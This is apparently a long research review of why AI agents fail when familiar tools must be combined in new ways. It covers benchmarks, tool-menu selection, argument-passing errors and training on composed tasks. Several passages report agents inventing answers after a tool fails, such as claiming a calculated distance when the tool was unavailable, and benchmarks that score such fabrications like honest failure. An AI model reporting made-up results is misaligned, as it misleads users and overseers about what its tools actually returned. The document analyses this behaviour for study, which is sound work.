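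The benchmark has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Scale AI reports scores for the public tasks and for the full set, from which the private scores can be calculated. GPT-5.4 scores 75.4% on public tasks and 65.8% on private ones. The public tasks could have entered its training data, but the private tasks may also be harder for some models, since the much older o3-pro shows a similar difference (48.8% against 40.2%). Muse Spark shows almost no difference (82.4% against 82.0%). The split was also not designed around combinations of tools, so a private task can use the same combination as a public one.

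Scale AI describes its ToolComp benchmark in *Agentic Tool Use (Enterprise)*. The benchmark has 485 requests that require the agent to use one tool's output to decide on the input for another. It has two parts, one with 11 tools and one with only web search and a Python interpreter. About 85% of the requests need at least three tools, and about 20% need seven or more calls.

ToolComp's most useful feature for measuring the gap is its full chain of correct calls for every request. Annotators produced these chains by checking each step of a model's attempt and correcting any that were wrong. A tester needs such correct histories to score each step separately and calculate the excess drop.

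### Everyday tasks for the newest models

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models than MCP-Atlas. It ran twelve models in five harnesses in November 2026, at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model could not run in one harness, which left 53,100 runs. The 100 tasks are everyday errands, such as finding a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. The agent works in a folder with a median of 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory.

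OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 62.5%, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 58.7%, and no other model reached 50%. The lowest score was 18.8%, for GPT-6 Luna.

The strongest models still fail more than a third of these errands, but much of this comes from strict grading. A run passes only if it meets every criterion, and the median task has 7.5. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. In 331 runs, the only fault was that the answer didn't name the files it relied on. Across the benchmark, 2,589 runs met every criterion for correct work but failed a safety criterion.

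The judge is another source of error. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own runs. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of the individual criteria they checked, but the human graders confirmed only 64 of the 80 failures it had recorded, so some runs counted as failures probably should have passed.

GPT-6 Astra tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. It passed all three attempts 48.8% of the time and at least one attempt 75.1% of the time, so it failed all three in about a quarter of cases. If its failures were random and spread evenly over the tasks, it would fail all three only about 5% of the time. An unfamiliar combination of tools could cause these repeated failures, but so could a criterion that the model habitually overlooks, such as naming its sources.

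ShellBench is also poorly suited to studying rare combinations of tools. Koc and colleagues sorted more than 10 million real requests into clusters by meaning and based their tasks on the 250 largest, minus 17 that were not coherent. The benchmark therefore represents what people commonly ask for, but it leaves out most of the unusual requests, which are more likely to need a new combination.

Other recent scores also show that performance depends heavily on the kind of work. Kimi K3.1 Pro came tenth of twelve on ShellBench with 35.4%, yet it leads Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a test of difficult command-line tasks, with 67.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is newer than any OpenAI model in ShellBench, scores 64.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that scores on OpenAI's test of everyday tasks rose from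 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to 80% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is a large improvement in nine months, though OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models.

### Do strong models depend on a familiar harness?

ShellBench includes one comparison that resembles the swapped training runs in the previous section. It ran three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models in both Codex, which is OpenAI's harness, and Claude Code, which is Anthropic's. If models do better with tools they have practised, each should score higher in its maker's harness.

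| Success rate (%) | Own maker's harness | Rival's harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 55.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.6 | 53.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21.3 | 15.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.9 | 37.4 | 4.5 |

All six models showed the gap. The average difference is 8.6 points for OpenAI's models and 2.7 for Anthropic's. Averaging those two figures cancels out any general advantage of one harness over the other and gives 5.7 points, a plausible estimate of how much a current model gains from familiarity with a harness. This agrees with Anthropic's statement that Claude is more reliable with the exact tool definitions it trained on.

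But the difference between harnesses is just as large for models with no connection to either company. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 9.0 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 9.6 points higher in Codex. With only two companies in the comparison, the pattern could be a coincidence. Koc and colleagues also caution that switching harness changes the instructions, tools and software at once. Even if familiarity is the cause, the effect comes from new tools and instructions and may not carry over to new combinations of familiar tools.

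### ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar environments

The best evidence that frontier models are getting better at handling novelty comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games without instructions. The agent has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In the foundation's later results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

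OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra featured a much higher score, 99.9%. Beam AI, a company that sells AI agents, advises developers in its post *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* to check how that score was achieved before they redesign their systems. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the 99.9% came from a harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company. The same model thus gained 37 points from a different harness on the same day, whereas the average scores of ShellBench's five harnesses differ by less than three points.

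Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't handle anything unlike their training, because an agent has to work out each game's rules as it plays, and practice on common tasks helps little with that. Scores have also risen so fast that older results are a less reliable guide to current models. For example, the best model on AgentEscapeBench was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, and newer models do far better in unfamiliar environments than the generation that benchmark tested.

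However, ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in new environments rather than on new combinations of familiar tools. A player uses the same few controls throughout and never has to pass information between tools, such as a client name from a calendar to an invoice search. An agent could be excellent at working out a game's rules and still send Harlow the old meeting time, because nothing in the office looks unfamiliar enough to make it check.

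### Is the gap shrinking, or is nobody measuring it?

Rising scores do limit how large the gap can be. Suppose a model has an overall success rate S on a benchmark, and a share w of the tasks need combinations that are new to it. The gap is largest when the model gets every known task right, so that all its failures fall on new ones. The generalisation gap G therefore can't exceed

(1 − S) / w

Muse Spark fails 17.8% of MCP-Atlas tasks. Its gap would be at most 18 points if every task used a new combination of tools, 36 if half did, and 89 if only a fifth did. These limits assume that the known and new tasks are equally hard.

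Nobody outside the companies knows w, but comparing the models is still informative. The older o3-pro fails 55.5% of the same tasks. For any fixed w, the largest gap consistent with its score is about three times the largest consistent with Muse Spark's. So for clear requests that take three to six calls, the largest possible gap has shrunk by about two-thirds, and the actual gap has probably shrunk too.

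The main weakness of this argument is that w may differ between the two models. If the newer model trained on many more combinations, fewer of the tasks would be new to it, and its overall score would rise even if it were no better than o3-pro at combinations it had never practised. This makes no difference to a user whose requests resemble the benchmark, but a user with unusual requests would see much less improvement than the scores suggest.

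The evidence is much weaker for longer tasks. The AgentEscapeBench results from early 2026 are consistent with anything from no excess drop to a very large one, depending on the model, and they mix new combinations with new tools and a new setting. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra fails 37.5% of runs. If a third of the benchmark's everyday errands needed a new combination, the gap could be as large as 100 points under the formula, so the score puts almost no limit on the gap's size.

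Benchmark designers have mostly not focused on unfamiliar combinations of tools. Koc and colleagues compare ShellBench with 26 other benchmarks, including AutomationBench, a set of 600 business workflows across 47 simulated applications. They record whether each one has personal tasks, realistic files, safety criteria, a grading rubric, several harnesses and human review, but not whether it separates practised combinations from new ones. Guo and colleagues compare benchmarks on whether they take agents outside familiar domains. Apart from their own benchmark, only two benchmarks, both made of puzzles, fully meet that standard, and neither has the agent run real tools.

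The gap is probably shrinking on short, clearly worded tasks, but its size on long tasks is unknown for the newest models. The 46-point excess drop in GPT-4o-mini is no reason to expect a similar one in GPT-6 Astra. However, an agent that scores well on common errands may still fail at an unusual one that takes thirty calls. The companies that build the models are in the best position to measure the gap because they hold the training records.

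## Why do agents fail when known tools must be combined differently?

Agents fail partly out of habit. An agent that has practised its tools in one order tends to keep to that order even after the instructions change. Other failures have less to do with the new combination: the agent may never have seen the tool it needed, the documentation may have been wrong, or the run may have become too long to keep track of. The most direct test of habit is OpenAgent, an artificial environment in which Lv and colleagues controlled what their models practised.

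### An experiment with twelve tools

Lv and colleagues based the environment on a public list of places in Beijing. Its twelve tools look up a place's name, phone number, coordinates, district, category or ticket price, or calculate the distance between two points. To stop the models from answering from memory, the team replaced names and phone numbers with random strings and used separate databases for training and testing.

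Three of the tools form a ring. One turns a name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a phone number, and the last turns a phone number into a name. None works in reverse, so to find the location for a phone number, the agent has to look up the name first and then the coordinates. Tasks take between one and six calls, most often two.

Lv and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the same 6,050 tasks, one with SFT and the other with GRPO. The GRPO copy earned 80% of its reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. On 880 test tasks with the familiar tools, the untuned model got 29.3% right, the SFT model 82.3% and the GRPO model 91.4%. The team then changed one aspect of the environment at a time. The table shows how many percentage points each model dropped from its own score on the familiar tasks. Where the team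 tried a change on several tools separately, the table gives the average drop.

| Change | Untuned | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague or indirect wording | 8.4 | 4.0 | 16.6 |
| Irrelevant detail in the request | 15.3 | 7.0 | 30.3 |
| Random tool name | 6.9 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Misleading tool name | 8.5 | 32.5 | 22.7 |
| New calculation rule in a tool | 0.1 | 9.6 | −1.1 |
| Message that redirects the agent to another tool | 6.2 | 24.9 | 2.2 |
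| Tool that returns nothing | 9.5 | 27.0 | 28.9 |
| Same tasks in a medical setting | 2.5 | 23.1 | 3.5 |
| Reversed dependencies | 9.1 | 42.6 | 47.7 |

GRPO produced the more robust model for most changes to the tools, but not for changes to the request. A friendly greeting and a long explanation around a phone number were enough to cause errors. Lv and colleagues emphasise RL's advantages, but these results are a reason not to treat it as the better method in general.

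### Reliance on familiar names

When random names such as `Tool_a2fb` replaced the real ones, so that the models could rely only on the tools' descriptions, the SFT model lost 17 points on average and the GRPO model lost 5.

To make tool names misleading, Lv and colleagues kept a familiar name but changed what the tool did. For example, `search_map_coordinates` was now described as a connection test that always returned the Eiffel Tower's coordinates, and a new tool with a different name did the real searches. In one of the published runs, a trained model still used the old tool to look up another place and reported the result as that place's location. The SFT model called the forbidden tool at rates between 8% and 23%, depending on the tool, while the GRPO model's rate never exceeded 6.4%.

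Lv and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model rely on meaning, while SFT makes it rely on symbols. The GRPO model's 23-point loss suggests that it relies on meaning only part of the time. It mostly avoided the forbidden tool but often failed to complete the task with the replacement.

Agents' reliance on tool names explains why they fail when a tool's role changes but its name doesn't. It is a weaker explanation for any failure on the consultancy's new request, where every name and description stays the same.

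### Carrying on despite feedback

In one test, the distance tool rejected a call and returned a message that it now required mode 3. The GRPO model repeated the call with mode 3. The SFT model wrote that the mode had changed, but it made up a reason (one of the two points was now the "main point") and called the phone lookup instead of retrying with mode 3.

To measure how quickly a model changes course, Lv and colleagues use the score

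e^−(n − 1)

where n is the number of times the model makes the outdated call. A model that stops after one attempt scores 1, and a model that makes three scores 0.14. When the message named a replacement tool, the GRPO model averaged at least 0.99 on each of the three tools tested, while the SFT model averaged between 0.12 and 0.32. The untuned model averaged between 0.72 and 1.00. It could already follow a redirection, and SFT took most of that ability away.

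The same habit shows up when it does little harm. Lv and colleagues added tools that combined two familiar steps in one call. The SFT model's use of these shortcuts stayed at about 1%, and it kept solving the tasks with separate calls, with almost no loss of accuracy. The GRPO model's use of one shortcut rose to 15%.

Lv and colleagues suspect the training data, because their SFT examples contained only successful runs. Each result in those runs matched the plan, so the model could learn to continue without checking. A model trained with RL makes mistakes during training and loses reward if it ignores an error message. This explanation is plausible and fits the untuned model's better scores. As a remedy, they propose adding disturbed runs to the SFT data, which the next section examines.

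But the GRPO model did well only when the message stated what to do. It lost 29 points when a tool returned an empty result, slightly more than the SFT model did, even though another tool could have done the same job.

### Treating a learned order as fixed

Reversing the dependencies in the ring swaps what the tools take as input and what they return. For example, training had a tool that took a phone number and returned a name, while the test has one that takes a name and returns a phone number. A model that reads the new descriptions can work out the new order, but a model that repeats its old sequence will need inputs it doesn't have.

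In the paper's summary table, the untuned model loses 8.5 points and the SFT models lose between 28 and 40, each against its own score on familiar tasks. The detailed results in the appendix show larger losses after training:

| Model | Familiar tasks (%) | Reversed tasks (%) | Points lost | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.3 | 20.2 | 9.1 | 31% |
| SFT, 200 steps | 65.6 | 16.9 | 48.6 | 74% |
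| SFT, 400 steps | 80.8 | 13.4 | 67.4 | 83% |
| SFT, 600 steps | 81.6 | 15.1 | 66.5 | 81% |
| SFT, 800 steps | 82.3 | 39.7 | 42.6 | 52% |
| GRPO, 280 steps | 91.4 | 43.6 | 47.7 | 52% |

Lv and colleagues don't explain why the two sets of figures differ, but in both, the trained models lose far more than the untuned one.

The untuned model had less to lose because it started at 29%. The last column adjusts for this, and the trained models still lose a larger share of their successes. Three of the SFT checkpoints even score below the untuned model on the reversed tasks. The GRPO model, however, still solves more than twice as many reversed tasks as the untuned model, so a large drop after training doesn't necessarily mean that the training made the agent worse at new combinations.

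The SFT model's score on reversed tasks rises from 15% to 40% between 600 and 800 training steps, while its score on familiar tasks barely changes. How much performance drops on reversed tasks therefore depends heavily on when training stops, and a developer who tracked only familiar tasks would see little difference between the two checkpoints.

Reversal also changes the tools' names, inputs and outputs, so new tools could account for some of the loss. The medical setting helps separate the two effects, because Lv and colleagues renamed all twelve tools and rewrote the requests but kept the dependencies between the tools. The GRPO model lost only 3.5 points in this setting, compared with 47.7 when they reversed the dependencies. This is the best evidence in the study that an unfamiliar dependency graph itself causes failures, because unfamiliar names and subject matter had so little effect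 on the same model. The contrast is weaker for the SFT model, which lost 23 points in the medical setting alone.

Lv and colleagues read individual runs and found that both trained models often acted as if the old dependencies still held, although the descriptions gave the new ones. Their call counts suggest some differences in behavior. After 400 and 600 training steps, the SFT models made about as many calls on reversed tasks as on familiar ones, as expected if they were repeating an old sequence. The GRPO model averaged 1.8 calls on reversed tasks, compared with 2.7 on familiar ones. It may have given up early, or it may have noticed that some two-step tasks now took only one step.

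The consultancy's new request is a milder change than a reversal because each tool's requirements are the same as before. A loss of 48 points is therefore probably near the most that habit alone would cause in such a model.

### Answering when no answer is possible

Lv and colleagues also removed the only tool that could solve a task, so the right response was to report that the task couldn't be done. The untuned model did so in 12.2% of cases, and no SFT checkpoint did so in more than 0.3%. In one run, the distance tool returned a message that it was unavailable, and the SFT model replied that it had calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres.

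The GRPO model usually detected the error. In one run it reported that the tool was unavailable, but then assumed a distance of "approximately 10000 meters" and gave that as its answer. In another it correctly refused. Lv and colleagues attribute the made-up answers to the reward, which was designed as if every task had a solution. A refusal could never receive the 80% of the reward reserved for a correct answer, so training gave the model no incentive to learn when to stop.

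In another run, a forced answer turned into a silent failure. The request was for the distance between two points but left out the latitude of one. The GRPO model copied the latitude from the other point, called the distance tool and reported 8,312 metres. The call succeeded and the answer looked precise, but the request had never fully specified the second location.

Benchmarks can encourage the same behaviour. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), tests such as *ToolLLM* score planning, tool calls and final answers, so an invented result and an honest report of failure get the same score when neither gives the right answer. A developer who selects models by these scores cannot favour the one that reports failure honestly.

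### Finding the tools a new request needs

Agents can also fail for reasons other than habit, at any point in a run. To carry out the request "Email the client I'm seeing next their latest invoice, and tell them when we meet", the consultancy's agent must first determine that it needs the calendar, which the request doesn't mention.

With four tools, the agent can at least see `list_events`. A company with thousands of tools can't put them all in the prompt, so its harness selects a few for each request. *The Menu Is an Execution Prior* (Yan, Lin and Wang, 2026) calls this selection a menu. Most harnesses choose it by how well each tool matches the words of the request. In the paper's example, the request is to email a customer a receipt. `SendEmailReceipt` matches perfectly, but it needs a receipt and an address, and the tools that provide them match less well and may be left out.

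Yan and colleagues built a menu that follows the dependencies instead. Their method looks for a tool that can run on what the user has supplied, adds tools that produce the missing inputs, and lists them in the order the agent will need them. They compared this menu with the official one from ToolBench, the collection of tools and tasks that came with *ToolLLM*. With either menu, the agent, a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, got 32 tools and at most eight calls. Changing only the menu raised its success rate on 304 tasks from 73.7% to 89.8%.

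The agent solved 50 tasks that it had failed with the official menu, and failed one that it had solved with that menu. For 27 of the 50, the official menu lacked at least one tool in the chain. For another 11, the tool that had to come first was missing or too far down the menu. The agent failed 80 tasks with the official menu, so missing or badly placed tools plausibly explain 38 of those failures, almost half. Someone who saw only the failed runs might have blamed the model's planning.

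The order of the tools mattered less than whether the list included the complete chain. When Yan and colleagues only reordered the official 32 tools, success rose to 77.3%. Their menu's advantage in listing the complete chain grew with task length, from 7 points for chains of three or four tools to 26 points for chains of seven or more.

The size of the improvement depends on the judge. On 50 harder tasks, GPT-3.5 as judge passed 70% of the runs with the new menu and 54% with the best rival method. GPT-5.5, a stricter judge, passed 34% and 30%, a difference of only two tasks.

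It is also unclear how much the method would help with a combination that nobody has used before, because it learns from records of past chains. It listed the complete chain for 70.4% of tasks with all of those records and for 51.0% without them, the same share as the official menu. When Yan and colleagues applied what it had learned on ToolBench to the tools of *TRAJECT-Bench*, the share of complete chains rose only from 24.7% with ordinary search to 25.4%. The consultancy's new request has no past chain to learn from, so a menu of this kind might leave out the calendar as well.

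Agents can choose the wrong tool even when the right one is available. *TRAJECT-Bench* found that models confuse similar tools and choose tools without paying attention to their parameters. The benchmark excludes duplicate tools but keeps some closely related ones that take different inputs, so an agent that considers only a tool's purpose can't tell them apart.

The parameters also matter for planning, because they show which tools can supply inputs to which others. Yan and colleagues found that adding lists of inputs and outputs to tool names raised the accuracy of predicting these links from 62.8% to 67.6%, while full descriptions added nothing further. For a new combination, an exact account of what `list_events` returns may therefore be more useful than a longer explanation of the calendar's purpose.

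### Passing a value to the next call

Once the agent has read the calendar, it has to take "Harlow" from the result and pass it to `find_invoice`. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, divide the errors at this point into five types:

- The call leaves out a necessary argument.
- The call adds a restriction that the user didn't ask for, such as a limit on the number of results.
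- The call uses an argument name that the tool doesn't have.
- The value has the wrong type or format, such as "Australia" where the tool expects an abbreviation.
- The value is valid but wrong for the task, such as "US" in a question about Australia.

The last of these is the most dangerous for the consultancy because the tool accepts the call. If the agent passes the name of last week's client, `find_invoice` returns a real invoice, and the wrong client receives it.

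Xiong and colleagues started with 600 correct runs for each of four models, then changed the tool documentation, the user's request or the tool results in 15 ways and ran each model again. The two most harmful changes were giving the wrong data type in the documentation and leaving a detail out of the request. GPT-4o-mini chose a value that didn't fit the task in 49% of runs with the first change and about 51% with the second. When a detail was missing, models tended to make it up.

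The study doesn't report how often a model errs when nothing changes, so these rates lack a baseline. The closest substitute is a change that only altered the style of the field names in the results (from `client_name` to `clientName`, for instance). GPT-4o-mini still gave an unsuitable value in 20% of those runs. Most other changes gave similar rates, so roughly 20% may be normal variation between runs, or errors in the automatic comparison with the original run. On that assumption, a wrong data type adds about 29 percentage points and a missing detail about 31. Meaningless field names in the results add nothing measurable, so this model could usually find a value in a badly labelled result.

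All five types of error can also occur in a single call, but in a chain the error carries over into later calls. More than half of the failed runs showed several types of error, and an unnecessary restriction was especially likely to occur together with a value that didn't fit the task. If the agent limits `list_events` to tomorrow's meetings, it may miss Harlow's on Thursday, choose another client, and make every later call correctly but for the wrong person.

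### Noticing a problem and recovering

An agent can still recover if it notices that something is wrong. *ToolFailBench* (2026) distinguishes four tool-use faults: skipping a necessary tool, ignoring its result, making up a result, and calling a tool for no reason. Of the 19 main models it tested, the best avoided all four in 86.33% of cases. The benchmark has only single-turn tasks, so these failures can't come from an unfamiliar sequence. They show that even good models sometimes disregard a tool's result.

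The consultancy's task is harder because the agent has to infer from its own action that the old meeting time is out of date. *ToolFailBench* doesn't cover such changes, and in OpenAgent the environment flags values that are no longer valid. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about stale values like this one, although the losses from empty results suggest that agents do badly when nothing explicitly reports a problem.

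Recovery has a large effect on the success of a whole run. Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability p, and notices and repairs the error with probability r. If the steps are independent, its success rate over L steps is

(1 − p(1 − r))^L

With p at 5% and r at 80%, the agent completes 95% of five-call tasks. If r falls to 20%, it completes 82%, although it makes no more errors than before. If the unfamiliar task also doubles p to 10%, it completes only 66%.

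New combinations could therefore lower success through more errors or fewer repairs. Lv and colleagues' results suggest that narrow SFT leads to both. When a tool returned an error message and an alternative was available, the final SFT model scored between 0.01 and 0.21 for trying something else, compared with 0.33 to 0.80 for the untuned model. The GRPO model scored between 0.15 and 0.52, and it also scored lower than the untuned model on two of the three tools.

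### Could something else explain the failures?

Long runs are hard for agents whether or not the combination of tools is new. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures, most of them not yet peer-reviewed. In one, web agents succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% of the same tasks when these came within a longer history, even though the prompt still contained the necessary information. They failed mostly because they lost track of the goal or got stuck in loops. In another, coding agents in long conversations reread files and repeated calls that had already failed.

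Poor tracking of a long history could explain much of the difficulty of 20-step puzzles like those in AgentEscapeBench. But it can't explain why the trained models failed on reversed dependencies in OpenAgent, where tasks take fewer than three calls on average and leave almost no history to track. In real work the two causes can reinforce each other, since an agent that starts with the wrong tool makes extra calls, which lengthen the history it has to track.

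Bad documentation is a stronger alternative explanation when the tools are real. Xiong and colleagues' results show that one wrong data type can spoil a call. Sometimes even perfect documentation wouldn't help, because the tool itself is incomplete. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audits 15 tools in ToolUniverse, a collection that gives agents access to scientific databases. Seven had confirmed failures on more than half of the test cases, usually because the tool offered only part of the database behind it, for example by lacking certain fields or filters. Misinterpretation by the agent appeared for only six tools, in 10% to 33% of cases. The audit is meant to illustrate the problem, and its figures don't describe tools in general.

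If `find_invoice` omitted invoices from before January without returning an error, the consultancy's agent could combine its tools correctly and still send the wrong file. A tester can detect this by calling the tool alone with the correct input. If that call also fails, the combination didn't cause the failure.

Poor documentation can't explain the central OpenAgent result either. The descriptions stated the new dependencies correctly, and the untuned model's performance fell far less with the same text. Similarly, the models tested in *TRAJECT-Bench* still chose wrong tools after He and colleagues had cleaned up the descriptions.

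No tools were hidden in OpenAgent either, because all twelve were in the prompt. The menu study shows that missing tools are a serious problem for agents with large libraries, but they are a fault in the harness. The most useful check is to rerun a failed task with every necessary tool on the menu. If the agent then succeeds, a better menu will help more than further training.

### Do the findings hold for larger models?

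The evidence for memorised order comes from one model with seven billion parameters and twelve tools in an artificial setting. Lv and colleagues repeated part of the study with a live service, replacing the distance tool with a commercial one that calculates driving distances. They retrained the models and saw the same patterns for changed names, redirections and refusals. This check replaced only one tool and did not test reversed dependencies.

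The other steps have broader support. Yan and colleagues found that their menu improved the performance of agents from three model families by 16.1, 12.8 and 6.9 points, so incomplete menus are a problem for more than one model. He and colleagues tested some of the largest models of 2025, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they confused similar tools. Xiong and colleagues' figures on arguments are older, and the newest models they used date from 2024.

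For frontier models of 2026, the closest evidence on tool order comes from AgentEscapeBench, where even the best model sometimes called a tool too early. The model may have been following a memorised order, guessing, or losing track of what it knew. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to train a large model with a known training history on one order and test it on another.

The effect should be weaker in such a model. Lv and colleagues trained their models on one direction of the ring thousands of times and never on the other, which is ideal for forming a habit. A frontier model is trained on far more tools in far more arrangements, so any one order should be a weaker habit, though very common sequences could still be strong ones. Many companies fine-tune small models on a handful of fixed workflows, which is much like Lv and colleagues' SFT. These companies should test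 for the same habits before they let users make new requests.

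## How far does training on more combinations help?

If an agent fails because it has practised its tools in too few combinations, the consultancy's developers could drill it on each tool separately until it rarely makes a mistake, or train it on tasks that combine the calendar, invoices and email in many different ways. Drills are easier to write and grade, but in controlled experiments they do little to improve performance on combinations, while combined tasks help a great deal. It is less clear how far this holds for real tools, because the largest experiment with tools did not report a test on combinations left out of training.

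### Practising the parts does not teach the whole

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared training on single skills with training on composed tasks, using data structures, the standard ways programs store information. A single-skill task might give the model the list [1, 2, 3] and ask it to insert 4 at position 2. A composed task gives it a series of insertions and deletions and asks for the final list. They used GRPO to train one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on composed tasks, for the same number of steps.

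The copy trained on composed tasks improved at both composed tasks and single operations. The copy trained on single operations often improved at those, but did little better than the original model on composed tasks. The difference was largest for segment trees, which have a branching dependency graph. To build one, the model splits a list into parts, summarises each part and then merges the summaries. Every copy was almost perfect at the individual operations, but as the lists grew longer, the score for building the whole tree soon fell to nearly zero for the copy trained only on single operations. The consultancy's new request also involves a merge, because the email needs a file from one tool and a time from another.

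Each composed task contained several operations, so training on composed tasks gave more practice than the same number of steps on single operations. But this can't explain the segment-tree result, because performance on the single operations was already close to perfect and more practice on them couldn't have helped much.

He and colleagues also explain mathematically why good parts are not enough. If ε is the model's error rate in single-skill practice, its chance of failing a composed task is at most

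C × ε

For each situation that comes up in correct runs of the composed task, we can divide the average number of times it comes up per run by its share of the practice. C is the largest of these ratios. It is at least T for a task with T steps, and it is larger if the task leads to situations that were rare during practice.

Suppose a composed task inserts the numbers 1 to 10 into an empty list, in order, and the model can do every insertion except inserting 10 into a list of nine. If practice covers the ten insertions equally, the model's error rate in practice is 10%. But it fails every composed task, because each one ends with the insertion it can't do. If its errors were independent and occurred at a 10% rate, it would complete 35% of the composed tasks.

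The problem is worse when a task branches. An agent that could call either the calendar or the invoice database next has to choose between them, and practice on single calls never includes such a choice. C then has no finite value, so even a perfect record on single calls doesn't guarantee any level of success on the whole task.

Conversely, practice on whole tasks also has to teach at least some of the parts, because a model that usually completes whole tasks must usually get the first step right. This assumes that a wrong first step ruins the task. An agent that can read an error message and try again may complete tasks even though it is weak at some of the parts, so the argument applies less strictly to tool use.

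He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a small function-calling pilot with 300 training requests of each kind. However, the composed requests required parallel calls, such as looking up the weather in several cities, so the pilot is weak evidence about chains in which `find_invoice` needs a name from `list_events`.

### What the composed practice has to contain

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used 24 artificial functions that alter text strings, and ten ways of connecting them. The connections determine which earlier results each function receives, much like the arrows in a dependency graph.

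Researchers first trained a model by SFT on chains of three functions, then continued with 300 steps of RL on either single functions or chains of three. They tested it on chains of four that had appeared in neither stage. The model solved 4.8% of them after SFT alone, 14.8% after RL on single functions and 42.6% after RL on chains of three.

Another of their experiments provides something most tool benchmarks lack, a comparison of known and new combinations of the same length. All the chains in this table have three functions:

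| Training | Known chains (%) | New chains (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all functions | 83 | 22 | 61 |
| The same, then RL | 98 | 55 | 43 |
| SFT without four of the functions | 84 | 15 | 69 |
| The same, then RL on all functions | 96 | 36 | 60 |

Length can't explain these gaps. RL more than doubled the score on new chains in both cases, but it didn't make up for the four functions that SFT had left out. Testing only on known chains would have shown almost no difference between the two final models (98% and 96%).

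Kong and colleagues also removed eight functions from the RL tasks to find out what would restore the model's ability to use them in chains. Practising the eight functions in isolation did little for performance on longer chains, but putting them back inside chains restored much of it. The team then removed one kind of wiring between calls, and found that training on short chains that used it helped more than training on long ones. For the consultancy, this suggests training on a two-call task in which `find_invoice` gets the client's name from `list_events`, rather than a ten-call task with the same link in the middle.

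### The case for learning the parts first

A third study seems to point the other way. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on biographies of invented people. Some questions required only facts the model had memorised, and others only facts in the prompt. Composed questions, such as what a new editor's business partner does for a living, required both.

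Here too, training on the parts separately did not teach the model to combine them reliably. After SFT on the two separate kinds of question, the model scored 28% on composed questions that joined known relations in a new way. After SFT on composed questions, it scored 76%.

RL on composed questions changed the ranking, greatly improving a model that had first learned both parts but barely helping one that had started with composed questions. The model that learned the parts first needed only 12,800 composed questions, less than 10% of the full set, to match the average score of a model trained on all 181,000 by SFT. RL also seems to have taught it something new instead of just making rare successes more common, since even with 512 attempts per question, it found fewer right answers before RL than after.

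Once the model knew the parts, it needed little further training to combine them, but learning the parts had taken about 91,000 examples. The average also overstates the parts-first model's advantage, because it includes questions with relations that never appeared in the training questions. The model trained by SFT on composed questions scored only 18% on those. Cheng and colleagues see this as evidence of rote memorisation, but the model was failing on relations it hadn't been trained on. On new combinations of known relations, it scored only 14 points lower than on familiar combinations.

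In all three studies, models did not reliably combine parts without practising combinations, but the results differ on how to begin training. Kong and colleagues got better results on new chains when SFT used chains, whereas Cheng and colleagues got better final results when SFT used parts. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of a part. The "atomic" questions in the biography study already require following two to five relations in a row, so the other two studies would count them as compositions. A model that has learned to answer them has practised chaining, though never between memorised facts and facts in the prompt.

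The overlap between the SFT and RL training data probably matters too. In the string experiments, RL helped least on new chains when SFT had already covered all the chains used in RL, and most when there was no overlap. The composed-first model in the biography study was trained with RL on further questions from the same composed training set, which may be why it gained so little.

Together, the results support SFT in which every tool appears in some short multi-call tasks, followed by RL on combinations that SFT left out. None of the three studies tested this approach with tools that use one another's outputs as inputs.

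### Building composed tasks from 448 services

*CompoWorld* is the largest of these attempts to train agents on combinations of tools. Yang, Xu and colleagues prepared the tasks and example runs in four stages:

1. A coding agent reads the public description of a service, such as a calendar, and writes a working imitation with its own stored records. A separate agent session tests the tools and sets aside those that fail. The result is a library of 448 services with 10,130 tools. A language model simulates the 7.1% of tools that ordinary code can't imitate reliably.
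2. A random walk goes through five services in seven to twelve visits, so it has to return to at least one. Each move from one service to the next means that the second needs information that only the first can provide.
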